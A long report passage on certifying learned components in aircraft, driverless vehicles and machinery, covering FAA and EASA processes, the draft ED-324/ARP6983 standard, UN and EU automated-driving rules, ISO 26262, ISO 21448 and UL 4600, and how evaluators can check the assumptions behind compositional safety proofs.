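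| Characteristic | What it covers | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | agreement with the expected outputs in the modelling data | advice within 100 ft of the expected altitude |
| Behaviour | outputs inside and outside the ODD | no advice if the aircraft's weight is out of range |
| Expected error | statistical error when the model is in use | average error below 50 ft on new flights |
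| Level of confidence | a quantitative assessment of how good the output is | the error figure holds with 95% confidence |
| Sensitivity | change in output when an input changes slightly | 100 kg more weight changes the advice by at most 200 ft |
| Data completeness | modelling data for all valid inputs | data for every weight from 40 to 80 tonnes |

A solver could prove that a small network with a few numerical inputs meets the sensitivity requirement for every valid input. The other rows depend more on data.

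### The Collins cruise-level adviser

The US avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace took a real function, Recommended Cruise Level, through this process. The function suggests the best altitude to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins and the FAA chose a level D function because the pilot makes the decision and a bad suggestion does little harm.

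Collins began by submitting a white paper describing the network's design, intended use and ODD. The paper also explained how the company had collected the data and trained the network, including the tools and settings, and gave test results showing that the trained network met its accuracy and reliability requirements.

The FAA evaluated this material within the existing certification framework and agreed with Collins on how such evidence could satisfy the airworthiness regulations. An approved issue paper (special project number SP06883WI-Q) records the agreement. It applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for types of equipment. The FAA did not relax any requirement on the grounds that the network was only part of the software.

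Bezzecchi and colleagues present the project as a demonstration that machine learning can be certified through existing processes. Darren Cofer, one of the three, works for Collins, so this is partly the applicant's own account. The agreement is an important but narrow precedent, because the FAA approved a method of showing compliance, and equipment built to a technical standard order still needs separate approval for installation in an aircraft.

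Choosing Level D also let the project avoid the hardest problems for a network, because that level requires neither coverage measurements nor tracing from requirements to source code. Collins also had a conventional algorithm to compare the network with, which a vision network lacks. Bezzecchi and colleagues list only descriptions and test results as evidence, and no proofs, so the case does not show how the FAA would treat a compositional argument.

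### The joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983

EUROCAE and SAE International formed a joint committee in 2019 to write a machine-learning standard that both authorities could recognise, as they already do with DO-178C. The standard will have two designations, ED-324 and ARP6983.

A machine-learning constituent is a bounded set of one or more models and the data processing they need, which developers treat as a single entity for assurance. It forms a level between the system and its hardware and software items, much as DO-297 adds a layer for modular avionics. Developers specify the constituent, manage its data, train and verify its models, and then implement them under the existing software and hardware standards.

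According to the slides in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only supervised learning in models that do not change in service, at levels no higher than C. Developers cannot use the standard if the safety assessment assigns a higher level. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. A later issue is to cover techniques such as reinforcement learning.

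The schedule for ED-324 has slipped. A first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited further comments from August to mid-September. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. The current listing, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still describes the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 and a committee meeting on 7 December. Supporting information and worked use cases are due by 30 June 2027.

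The December date may be approximate, because the same page dates the committee's statement of concerns to 31 December 2020, although SAE International issued it on 30 April 2021. Publication would not by itself oblige either authority to accept the standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that the standard emphasizes the development process over evaluation of the deployed model. EASA's main worry is whether the standard will be ready in time for the European rules.

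### EASA's rulemaking task, RMT.0742

Those rules are the subject of RMT.0742. Its terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, set the goal of meeting the requirements of the EU's AI Act in a form suited to aviation. EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist or cooperate with people.

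Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, but EASA had yet to respond to them on 10 September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (AIN, 2025) reported that EASA planned it for 2026, but it had not appeared when Ryan wrote. Legislators also amended the AI Act in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026).

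In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 applications, and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The FAA and EASA are also trying to limit duplicated work. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that their leaders will regularly review certification pathways and flight deck automation.

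### Which rules credit a compositional proof

Only DO-333, used with DO-178C, offers an established route to credit for the proof itself:

| Rule | Treatment of a compositional proof |
|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-333 | credit for showing that the parts' requirements imply the software's requirements, if the team justifies the assumptions and qualifies the tools |
| DO-297 | credit for accepted modules and applications, but the integrator must still verify the assembled system |
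| EASA's concept paper | possible by agreement; EASA is exploring formal methods |
| FAA issue paper | possible by agreement, with no published precedent in the Collins case |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | no specific credit announced |
| RMT.0742 | no specific credit announced |

The draft ED-324 also limits what developers can establish by verifying components separately. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers cannot show at the level of individual items that the implemented model is faithful to the trained one, and must assess this after integrating the model into the system or its software.

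For an aircraft that taxis by itself, a team could seek DO-333 credit for the proofs about its conventional controller, monitor and backup, and negotiate the evidence for the network separately. DO-178C requires a plan for the software aspects of certification, which the team should agree with the authority before starting most of the work. The plan should name the objective that each proof is meant to meet, the assumptions that tests or monitors still have to check, and the tools that need qualification. If the authority rejects the use of a proof for an objective, the team can still arrange tests instead.

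## Obtaining approval for road vehicles and machinery

Aviation authorities give credit for individual activities that meet listed objectives. The new rules for driverless road vehicles instead require the manufacturer to submit a safety case for the whole driving system. Contracts and a composition proof can form part of that case. Authorities judge the case together with audits of the manufacturer, tests of the vehicle's behaviour and reports on vehicles in use.

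### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted the same rules for self-driving cars under two treaties. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) explains that under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, countries accept vehicles produced in another member country without further checks. The United States, Canada and China do not belong to that agreement and voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition.

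Regulation No. 185, the version for the 1958 agreement, will take effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of a notice dated 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). There are 62 parties, so 13 would have to object by the end of January 2027 to block it.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, describes the main duties:

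| Part | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| Safety case | present claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk, covering its safety objectives, its hazards, the measures against them and its validation for the intended use |
| Safety management system | run processes for safety from development to use on the road, with periodic internal and external audits |
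| Testing | combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and show that the simulation tools are credible |
| Monitoring after sale | investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities and use them to update the hazard analysis |
| Data recorder | store safety-related data, protect it from manipulation and make it retrievable in a standard format |

Authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests before they accept a claim.

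The manufacturer must also describe the operational design domain (ODD), including road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. In the braking example, the ODD would include the dry road and clear weather. The assumption that an obstacle is in view from 42.4 m is harder to place there, because a pedestrian can step out from behind a van at 15 m. The braking contract guarantees nothing in that case, but the draft still requires the system to try to reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid. A vehicle at 20 m/s would cover 4 m before the brakes took effect and hit the pedestrian at about 16 m/s. At 10 m/s it would stop after 10.3 m. The safety case therefore needs another contract that limits speed where parked vehicles block the view.

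The draft sets no numerical performance limits. It requires, for example, that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) distinguishes such general requirements from specific ones, using the older UN regulation on automated lane keeping. A specific requirement, such as a minimum following distance, gives a pass or a fail in each test. For a general one, the manufacturer must show how the system responds in relevant scenarios and argue, with quantified evidence, that the response is good enough.

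According to Connected Automated Driving, the system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver. The United Kingdom has proposed guidance that would have manufacturers explain how they apply this benchmark. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) lists two approaches, one based on a reference driver and the other on behaviour. Suppose the reference driver takes 0.75 s to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². From 20 m/s, this driver needs 15 + 28.6 = 43.6 m to stop. The vehicle in the braking example needs 37.3 m, because its shorter delay outweighs its weaker brakes. A proof can directly support this comparison of stopping distances, but it cannot show that the vehicle notices a child behind a hedge as early as a careful driver would.

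Countries are still working out how to apply the rules. *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, reports that the forum may adopt its guidance document in March 2027, two months after the regulation is due to take effect. Papers from autumn 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, raise further problems. In one, the United Kingdom lists requirements in the regulation with no matching assessment, and assessments with no matching requirement. An applicant could have good evidence of meeting a requirement that has no assessment, but not know how the authority will judge that evidence.

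### Approving the driving system apart from the vehicle

In one of these papers, directly relevant to compositional assurance, the United Kingdom and its Vehicle Certification Agency examined whether authorities could approve a driving system as a separate technical unit, as they already do for some other vehicle equipment. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, this would allow independent audits of the supplier and avoid repeating the assessment for every vehicle type. The paper also describes expected problems with dividing the requirements, establishing who is legally responsible, and getting suppliers and carmakers to share information with each other. It suggests that the two share safety management duties and that validation still take place in the vehicle.

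The braking example shows why the vehicle matters. A driving system designed for a deceleration of at least 6 m/s² could go into a van that manages only 5 m/s² when loaded. The braking distance from 20 m/s would rise from 33.3 m to 40 m, so the van could hit an obstacle it should have stopped 5 m short of. A separate approval would have to state the assumption about the brakes, and the van's manufacturer would have to show that the van meets it.

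Other designs have few separate components. Japan has asked the forum to consider end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Its paper describes concerns about reproducing the model's behaviour and finding the cause of an accident. Engineers can't write a contract between perception and planning in such a system because it has no interface there, but they could still write contracts for the whole model, the brakes, and a monitor with a backup.

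The Netherlands has proposed an audited management system for AI, covering data, model development, changes and monitoring. It is meant to avoid AI tests for each product and a new approval whenever the manufacturer updates a model. The proposal's weakness is that auditing a process gives only indirect evidence about the product. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) uses audit reports in this way, to support claims that documented processes for incident analysis or safety-case updates have passed a check. A manufacturer could follow an approved retraining process and still produce a network whose distance errors exceed 2 m, which only new measurements would reveal.

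### The European Union and the United States

The European Union (EU) already had its own rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which requires an authority to approve the driving system before sale. The original text covers vehicles within a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between two hubs, and automated parking. The regulation defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD.

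The regulation's technical annex gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative limit, but manufacturers may justify a different measure. Demonstrating this rate from driving data alone, at 95% confidence, would take about 30 million hours without a death. The manufacturer therefore has to combine several kinds of evidence. Its application must describe the system's functions, major components and software architecture, how the system handles failures, and how the manufacturer selects scenarios and validates the system. A set of contracts could organise much of this material.

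In the United States, no authority approves a car before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects afterwards and order recalls. Sidley points out that federal law requires these standards to be specific and objective. A duty to argue that a risk is reasonable fits badly into such a system, because two competent reviewers may disagree about the same argument.

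The US vote for the UN rules does not change American law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start a national process for adopting some or all of the text, and to give its reasons if it cannot. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not write the UN text into its regulations, but expects the text to influence what American regulators consider credible evidence.

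NHTSA is revising its voluntary guidance instead. On 31 July 2026 it opened a year-long consultation on the revision, which may include chapters on safety cases and safety management systems (summarised by GlobalAutoRegs). It is also working on exemptions for commercial deployment, which *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (NHTSA, 2026) covers. Federal rules therefore do not require an American manufacturer to write a compositional safety case before it sells a vehicle, though it can write one for its own use, its insurers or foreign authorities.

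### Three standards behind the safety case

The EU regulation distinguishes functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctions, from operational safety, which concerns hazards that arise without a fault in the system. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, and ISO 21448 covers operational safety. A third standard, UL 4600, covers the safety case.

ISO 26262 requires engineers to rate each hazard for the severity of the harm, how often the driving situation occurs, and how hard it is for the people involved to avoid the harm. The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. D is the strictest, the reverse of the order in aviation. A complete loss of braking in ordinary traffic would receive the highest rating on all three scales and therefore ASIL D. If the situation were rare enough to rate two steps lower for frequency, the hazard would receive ASIL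 B.

ISO 26262 recommends formal verification of software architecture and individual software units at levels C and D, and neither recommends nor discourages it at A and B. It highly recommends requirements-based tests at every level. Developers may use a different combination of methods if they justify it, but the standard has no counterpart to DO-333, which sets detailed conditions for replacing a test with a proof.

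Engineers may also divide a strict requirement between two sufficiently independent elements. An ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, or one ASIL D requirement and one with no ASIL, which needs only ordinary quality management. In principle, this permits a network with no ASIL alongside a monitor and backup developed to ASIL D. As in aviation, the team has to prove that the elements are sufficiently independent.

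Suppliers often develop a component before they know which vehicle will use it. ISO 26262 calls such a component a safety element out of context. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the vehicle and which safety requirements it expects the component to receive, then develops the component to meet those requirements. The carmaker later checks the assumptions against the real vehicle.

Suppose a supplier has developed the perception unit from the braking example for speeds up to 20 m/s, clear weather and a maximum error of 2 m. If the carmaker's vehicle travels at 25 m/s, one of the assumptions fails. The carmaker can limit the speed, or the two firms can change the unit and analyse the effects of the change. This arrangement is effectively a contract, and the carmaker discharges the supplier's assumptions by checking them against the vehicle. The ASIL also serves part of the same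 purpose as the confidence field that Graydon and Bate proposed. But the standard allows assumptions in ordinary language and does not require a proof that the components' requirements together imply the vehicle's. An integrator who wants that proof must first translate the supplier's text into a formal contract, which may introduce mistakes.

ISO 21448 covers cases where every part works as designed but the vehicle is still dangerous. The downhill slope in the braking example is one, because the brakes and software had no fault but the specification left out slopes. A low sun that hides a pedestrian from a camera is another. The standard calls such circumstances triggering conditions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) connects the standard with rare situations and inputs unlike the training data, which cause problems in perception and planning.

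Under ISO 21448, engineers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They test and improve the system in the known hazardous scenarios. They also look for unknown ones, for example with varied simulations and long drives in real traffic, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A proof can help with the known scenarios by showing that the vehicle stops in time on every slope up to 5%. It helps little in finding unknown ones, because a model contains only the conditions that somebody thought to include.

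UL 4600, first published in 2020, lists the topics that a safety case for an autonomous product must address and requires an independent assessment of the case. It leaves the choice of design and test methods to the developer and sets no minimum number of test miles. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the case still holds in use. To check the claim that distance reports are accurate to 2 m, a vehicle could store each report and compare it with the better measurement it obtains after driving closer.

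The Commission has tested more general indicators on a US collection of recorded driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and the time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that, given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, the indicator ranks the crash as more dangerous 88.3% of the time. The recordings show human drivers, so the indicators may work less well for software that fails in other ways.

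| Standard | Where a proof can serve | Where scenarios and road data are needed |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | software architecture and units, especially at ASIL C and D | tests of the integrated software, hardware and vehicle |
| ISO 21448 | behaviour under conditions that engineers have identified and modelled | the search for unknown hazards, and the estimate of remaining risk |
| UL 4600 | any claim, if the case also supports the proof's assumptions | indicators that confirm or contradict claims during use |

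### Does approval move the test onto public roads?

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that the EU regulation has changed what approval means. He starts from Jenna Burrell's three reasons why outsiders cannot understand an algorithm: its owner keeps it secret, they lack technical training, or machine learning at scale works in ways that even experts cannot follow. He adds a fourth reason, that a vehicle's behaviour also emerges from its interactions with an open physical environment, so nobody can inspect that behaviour in advance or reproduce all of it in a laboratory.

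He identifies three responses in the regulation. ODDs restrict where the vehicle may drive. Scenario-based tests evaluate how the whole system behaves rather than how particular components work. Road tests and surveillance after sale remove the boundary between testing and use. In his view, this makes members of the public subjects in an experiment, and approval never settles the uncertainty. Regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after vehicles are on the market.

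In the regulation's preamble, the European Commission says that driving systems are too complex to assess by performance requirements and tests alone. It therefore adds the manufacturer's documentation, an audited safety management system and data from use, so that the evidence covers the system's whole lifetime. The assessment also relies heavily on traffic scenarios, so the regulation defines the use cases they belong to, such as a shuttle on a fixed route or a car that parks itself. The UN forum made a similar choice. Its Japanese co-chair told delegates that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026)).

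Judging behaviour is also practical because it lets authorities assess systems with very different designs, including end-to-end models that have no separate perception component. A component can also make harmless errors, as TaxiNet did when a wrong reading still led to the correct turn.

Eriksson's description of the tests needs qualifying, because the application must describe the system's components, architecture and handling of failures, and an authority can ask how the parts work. But a description is weaker evidence than a verified contract. A vehicle may also behave well in a scenario by luck, as in the highway simulations by Goyal and colleagues, where perception violated its contract without causing a crash. Contracts would let an authority examine such near-failures before approval, so fewer would be discovered only on public roads.

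They would not remove the need for monitoring after sale, because some hazards are too rare for any feasible test programme to reveal and traffic changes over time. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) likewise treats the UN rules as the start of an evolving framework, not as a definitive validation of the technology.

Secrecy, the first of Burrell's reasons, limits what anyone outside the process can check. The manufacturer gives its safety case and occurrence reports to the authority, which does not normally publish them. Outsiders can read the regulation, learn that an authority has granted approval and watch how the vehicles behave, but they cannot tell from this whether the authority accepted a weak argument.

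American crash reporting is more open because NHTSA publishes data from the incidents that companies must report. NHTSA has asked to renew this reporting for three years in a shortened form. The reports do not include the total distance driven, so they cannot be used alone to calculate a crash rate. Twenty crashes would mean one every 50,000 miles if the fleet drove one million miles, but one every 500,000 if it drove ten million.

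Publishing the contracts without the confidential evidence would help outsiders check them. If a manufacturer stated that its vehicle always stops at least 5 m from a stationary obstacle on a dry, level road, one good recording of a stop at 2 m could refute the claim. Recordings of correct stops would add some support, but outsiders would still need the test results and proofs to judge how often the claim might fail.

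### Oxa's driverless tractor

Machinery follows separate EU rules. A new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and one driverless machine has already been certified under it. In *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety*, Browning (2026) reports that the German testing group TÜV SÜD certified a tractor that tows goods around ports and logistics yards using self-driving software from the British company Oxa. TÜV SÜD assessed how the tractor detects obstacles, avoids collisions and resists cyberattacks. It says the tractor is the first machine it has certified in which AI performs safety functions.

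Until now, manufacturers could themselves declare that most machinery complied. Oxa's chief executive, Paul Newman, says this will no longer be possible for machinery that relies on machine learning for safety. A notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state, will have to assess it before the manufacturer can sell it in Europe. The regulation refers to systems with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". There is some room for dispute about whether this covers a network that stops changing once training ends, though Newman's reading is the cautious one.

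The regulation also lists learned safety components separately from the machines that contain them. A supplier could therefore submit a collision-avoidance unit for assessment by itself. This resembles the separate approval that the United Kingdom is considering for driving systems. The builder of the complete machine would still have to assess the machine's risks, which includes checking that its brakes and sensors match those the unit was designed for.

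This will matter for Oxa, which sells its sensors, computers and software as a package for new or existing industrial vehicles and plans to add more vehicle types during 2027. A tractor may need twice the distance to stop when it is pulling a heavy trailer, so evidence about the software does not show that a different vehicle will stop in time. Location matters too, because the first certified tractors are on their way to a port in Dubai, where glare and dust could invalidate assumptions that held in a European yard.

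The certification shows that an independent body will accept a learned safety function in a working machine. Browning's report gives no error rates, test conditions or assurance levels, and mentions no formal proof. Other manufacturers can use the report to see which functions they should expect questions about, but not how much evidence TÜV SÜD considered enough.

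## Checking what the proofs leave open

If a proof checker has accepted every proof in a team's compositional case, an evaluator learns little by checking the proofs again. The case can still be wrong in what the team wrote down before proving anything, such as its assumptions, specification and division into components. An evaluator can probe these with five questions.

### Are all the assumptions written down?

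A proof about a model applies to a real vehicle only if the assumptions connecting the two are true. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, examined which of these assumptions researchers state. They collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. Of these, 43 concerned verification, 36 control and 25 runtime assurance. From each paper they extracted the guarantees and the conditions behind them, looking for phrases such as "given" and "provided that" as well as "assume". They discarded unfalsifiable conditions, such as "the environment behaves reasonably".

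This left 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions. They sorted the assumptions using 14 labels in four categories. An assumption can carry several labels, so the shares below are of 637 labels:

| Category | What it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | form and accuracy of the model, properties of neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints | surroundings, people, faults, simulators and other outside tools | 19.0% |
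| Physical | dynamics, limits of brakes and other actuators, starting states, timing | 18.7% |
| Interface and estimation | sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Assumptions about sensing and perception had the smallest share, although a vehicle must detect an obstacle to avoid it. They made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind performance guarantees. Papers rarely stated assumptions specific to neural networks and usually treated a network as a general kind of model, such as a smooth function. Many safety guarantees also held only from certain starting states, as in the crosswind proof.

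Li and colleagues caution that their search favoured papers with explicit guarantees and that page limits may explain some omissions. Their figures therefore do not show what industrial teams leave out. An evaluator can still use the 14 labels as a checklist, asking which assumptions the case relies on under each.

The braking example fails this check under timing and sensing. Li and colleagues cite a proof that limits how many measurements may go missing in any window of a given length, but the braking contracts have no such limit. With reports every 0.1 s, waiting for the next one can reduce the margin from 5 m to 3 m. Each missing report reduces it by another 2 m, so one leaves a margin of 1 m, and after two in a row the vehicle hits the obstacle.

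In testing, an unstated assumption shows up as a run that breaks the system's guarantee even though every stated assumption held and every component met its contract. Engineers can recognise such a run only if they log the assumptions along with the results. The best way to show what a proof leaves open is to list the assumptions behind each guarantee, with figures for how the guarantee weakens as each assumption weakens. For missing reports, the team would give the remaining margins of 3 m, 1 m and zero.

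### Is the specification complete and right?

Aviation has worked on this problem since at least 1992, when the software standard DO-178B appeared. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that the standard's successor, DO-178C, requires software requirements to be accurate, unambiguous, consistent, verifiable and free of unintended functions. By Zietsman's account, a set of requirements is complete under DO-178C when the tracing between requirements, code and evidence has no gaps. This test finds missing links, but not a requirement that nobody thought of or a wrong requirement that developers faithfully implemented and tested.

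In September 1993, an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, overran the runway and hit an embankment, killing two of the 70 people on board. The ground spoilers, panels on the wings that press the aircraft onto its wheels, must never open fully in flight. The software therefore opened them only if each main landing gear leg carried at least 6.3 tonnes or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers could deploy only if the weight condition was met.

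The pilots expected a crosswind and landed with the right wing low. The left gear touched down about nine seconds after the right, more than halfway along the runway. Until then, one leg carried too little weight and the wheels, sliding on water, turned too slowly to meet the conditions for opening the spoilers, so the software kept them closed, as specified. Polish investigators attributed the accident mainly to the crew's decisions but also named the design features that had limited the use of the brakes.

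Tan cites Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's (1997) argument that a specification satisfies a requirement only in combination with knowledge about the world. At Warsaw, the requirement was that the spoilers open when the aircraft is on the ground, and the specification used weight and wheel speed. The two agree only if every aircraft on the ground has enough weight on both legs or wheels turning fast enough. That assumption was false, and a correct proof about the software could still have relied on it.

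After such a failure, investigators find that every component worked as specified. To find the problem earlier, a team can write the connecting statement as a separate claim and test it against records. Here, engineers could have searched data from past landings for moments when the aircraft was on the ground but neither condition held. They could also have searched for such moments in a simulator by varying bank angle and water depth. Reviewers can also test a specification by inventing behaviour that it should forbid and checking that the specification rules it out.

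The same discipline applies to a model's accuracy. In Tan's case study, an AI system wrote the program that defined the geometry of part of an aircraft wing, and the program passed all 23 automatic checks. The calculated stresses were favourable, but there was too little evidence that dividing the part into a finer mesh would give the same results. The procedure referred the stress criteria to an engineer for judgement instead of recording a pass.

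### Does the hazard decompose at all?

A contract describes one component at its boundary, but a hazard may come from how several components interact. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was probably lost for this reason in December 1999. When its legs unfolded about 1,500 m above the surface, the jolt could cause a brief false signal from the touchdown sensors. Engineers knew this, but the software's requirements did not include it. According to the review board's most probable explanation, the software stored the signal and shut down the engines as soon as it began to use touchdown data, 40 m above the ground. The lander, already descending at 13 m/s, would then have hit the surface at about 22 m/s.

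Shared resources create a similar problem. Suppose a vehicle's electrical supply delivers 12.6 V minus 0.05 V for every ampere drawn. Full braking draws 20 A and the perception computer draws 15 A. Either load alone leaves the voltage above 11.5 V, but both together lower it to 10.85 V. The perception computer guarantees its reports only at 11 V or more, so they could stop just as the vehicle brakes. Each team's tests would pass, and so would a composition proof that treats the voltage as part of the environment.

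The warning sign is an assumption about something that several components affect but none guarantees. The team can fix this by giving the power supply its own contract. The supply guarantees 11 V if the total current is at most 32 A, and each component guarantees to stay within its share of that current. Here the brakes and the perception computer together need 35 A, so the composition check fails and the team finds the conflict before building the vehicle.

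Common causes of failure undermine arguments that rely on two components not failing together. If each of two sensors fails once in 1,000 trips and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million trips. If 5% of each sensor's failures have a cause that disables both, such as ice, both fail about once in 20,000 trips. Similarly, when one AI model writes a specification and another reviews it, both may make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues (2025), cited by Tan, studied more than 350 language models and found that their errors were substantially correlated, even between models from different providers.

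Contracts cannot reveal hazards that nobody has considered, so engineers need a hazard analysis of the whole system before they divide it. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed one for this purpose, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts name the losses to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls what, including people. For each control action, they ask in which situations it would be unsafe. The command "brake fully" could be unsafe in four ways:

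| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| missing when needed | an obstacle is ahead and the vehicle does not brake |
| given when it causes harm | the vehicle brakes fully with a lorry 8 m behind it |
| too early, too late or in the wrong order | late reports delay braking past the threshold |
| stopped too soon or continued too long | the brakes release when the obstacle drops below the camera's view |

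Finally, the analysts look for the causes of each unsafe case, which may be a failed part, a controller's inaccurate model of the situation or a conflict between two controllers. They also turn each unsafe case into a constraint on the system. In the braking example, no contract mentions the vehicle behind, so a valid proof would not address the unsafe case in the second row.

An evaluator should therefore ask for a table that links each constraint to the contracts that enforce it. If no set of contracts enforces a constraint, the team needs a separate argument about the whole system, supported by integrated tests. STPA relies on the analysts' knowledge and does not prove that the list of constraints is complete, but it helps them look for accidents in which no component fails.

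### Does the system have interfaces to write contracts on?

Some driving systems are single models that turn camera images and a passenger's instructions into driving commands. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for one of them, SimLingo. It divides the argument by function, instruction and driving situation, but not the model itself.

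In their hazard analysis, Yu and colleagues listed five functions, including processing camera input, reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions. They also listed nine situations, such as being at an intersection, overtaking and reversing. The same instruction can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another, so the case includes separate arguments that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and that it accepts safe ones. The second argument matters because a car that rejected every instruction would never reach its destination. Yu and colleagues extended the usual hazard analysis to cover safe instructions and their expected outcomes, and turned both arguments into templates for similar systems.

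The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe within a stated context, which is the CARLA simulator with a camera as the sensor and other road users who behave randomly. The case therefore does not cover a car on a real road.

Dividing an argument by situation is legitimate, but it gives an evaluator less than contracts between components would. Situations overlap, as when a car changes lanes while speeding up near an intersection, and separate evidence for each does not cover the combination. If SimLingo accepts a dangerous instruction, the argument does not help engineers locate the fault. Retraining the model also puts the evidence for every situation in doubt, whereas a new perception network in the modular vehicle left the speed limiter's evidence intact.

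Zheng and colleagues recommend building the missing interfaces into the design. They propose using large pretrained models to turn sensor data into a symbolic world model, an explicit record of objects, their positions and how they relate, which planning software then uses. Engineers can write contracts for this record, choose tests based on which objects and relations have already been covered, and monitor those objects and relations in operation.

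Data can match an interface's defined format and still be misinterpreted. Suppose perception measures distance from a camera 2 m behind the front bumper, while the planner expects distance from the bumper. A report of 44 m passes every format check, but the true clearance is 42 m. Zheng and colleagues want each record to state its units, coordinate system, period of validity and uncertainty, and want engineers to verify each translation between representations. Their proposal is a research agenda, and it gives no evidence that a system built this way drives as well as an end-to-end model.

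The controls also have to depend on the information in the interface. SimLingo produces a commentary on its driving, and a contract could require that commentary to mention every pedestrian within 30 m. Meeting the contract would guarantee nothing about the driving unless the commands depended on the commentary. Engineers can test for this dependence by altering the commentary, for instance by adding a pedestrian, and observing whether the car's behaviour changes accordingly.

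The strongest reply is to design the system so that the planner receives only the record. If the team has an end-to-end model it cannot change, it should treat the whole model as one component without guarantees. Safety then depends on a monitor and a backup, which need their own trustworthy measurements.

### Who can produce and review the proofs?

Few engineers have experience with the more demanding methods. Model checking dominated the 181 papers in the survey by Azaiez and colleagues. Only 18 papers used theorem proving, in which people usually guide the proof. Only 31 (17%) combined different formal methods, up from 13% in an earlier survey, although a system with both decision software and continuous motion often needs more than one. The search terms named the most common methods, which may have inflated the counts for those methods. The survey covers research papers and does not show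 how many manufacturers use any of these methods.

The amount of work helps to explain the low numbers. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) cites figures for seL4, an operating system kernel with a machine-checked proof. The main proofs take about 165,000 lines to cover 8,700 lines of code, or about 19 lines of proof per line of code. When the developers added one feature, repairing the proofs took about a person-year.

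Dividing work among people is supposed to be a strength of compositional methods, but members of the seL4 project reported that in practice the "interfaces are rarely small or stable". They could divide the proofs only after designing special calculi for the main steps. Amazon Web Services found that, with automated tools, small and seemingly unrelated edits could make previously verified code fail verification, which delayed releases in one project.

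A team struggling to maintain its proofs typically has only one person who can explain them, or a verified version months behind the product. An evaluator can ask how long the last few proof repairs took, and have someone outside the team rerun the proofs on the current version. Human reviewers should then focus on the theorem statements, definitions and assumptions, which the proof checker takes as given.

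### What AI-written proofs change

AI has sharply reduced the work of writing proofs. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Engineers and mathematicians at Axiom directed dozens of AI agents, which rewrote the proof in 24 days as about 43.1 million lines for the proof assistant Lean. Someone reading 1,000 lines an hour would need more than 20 working years to finish, so people have to rely on the checker and on a careful reading of the final statement.

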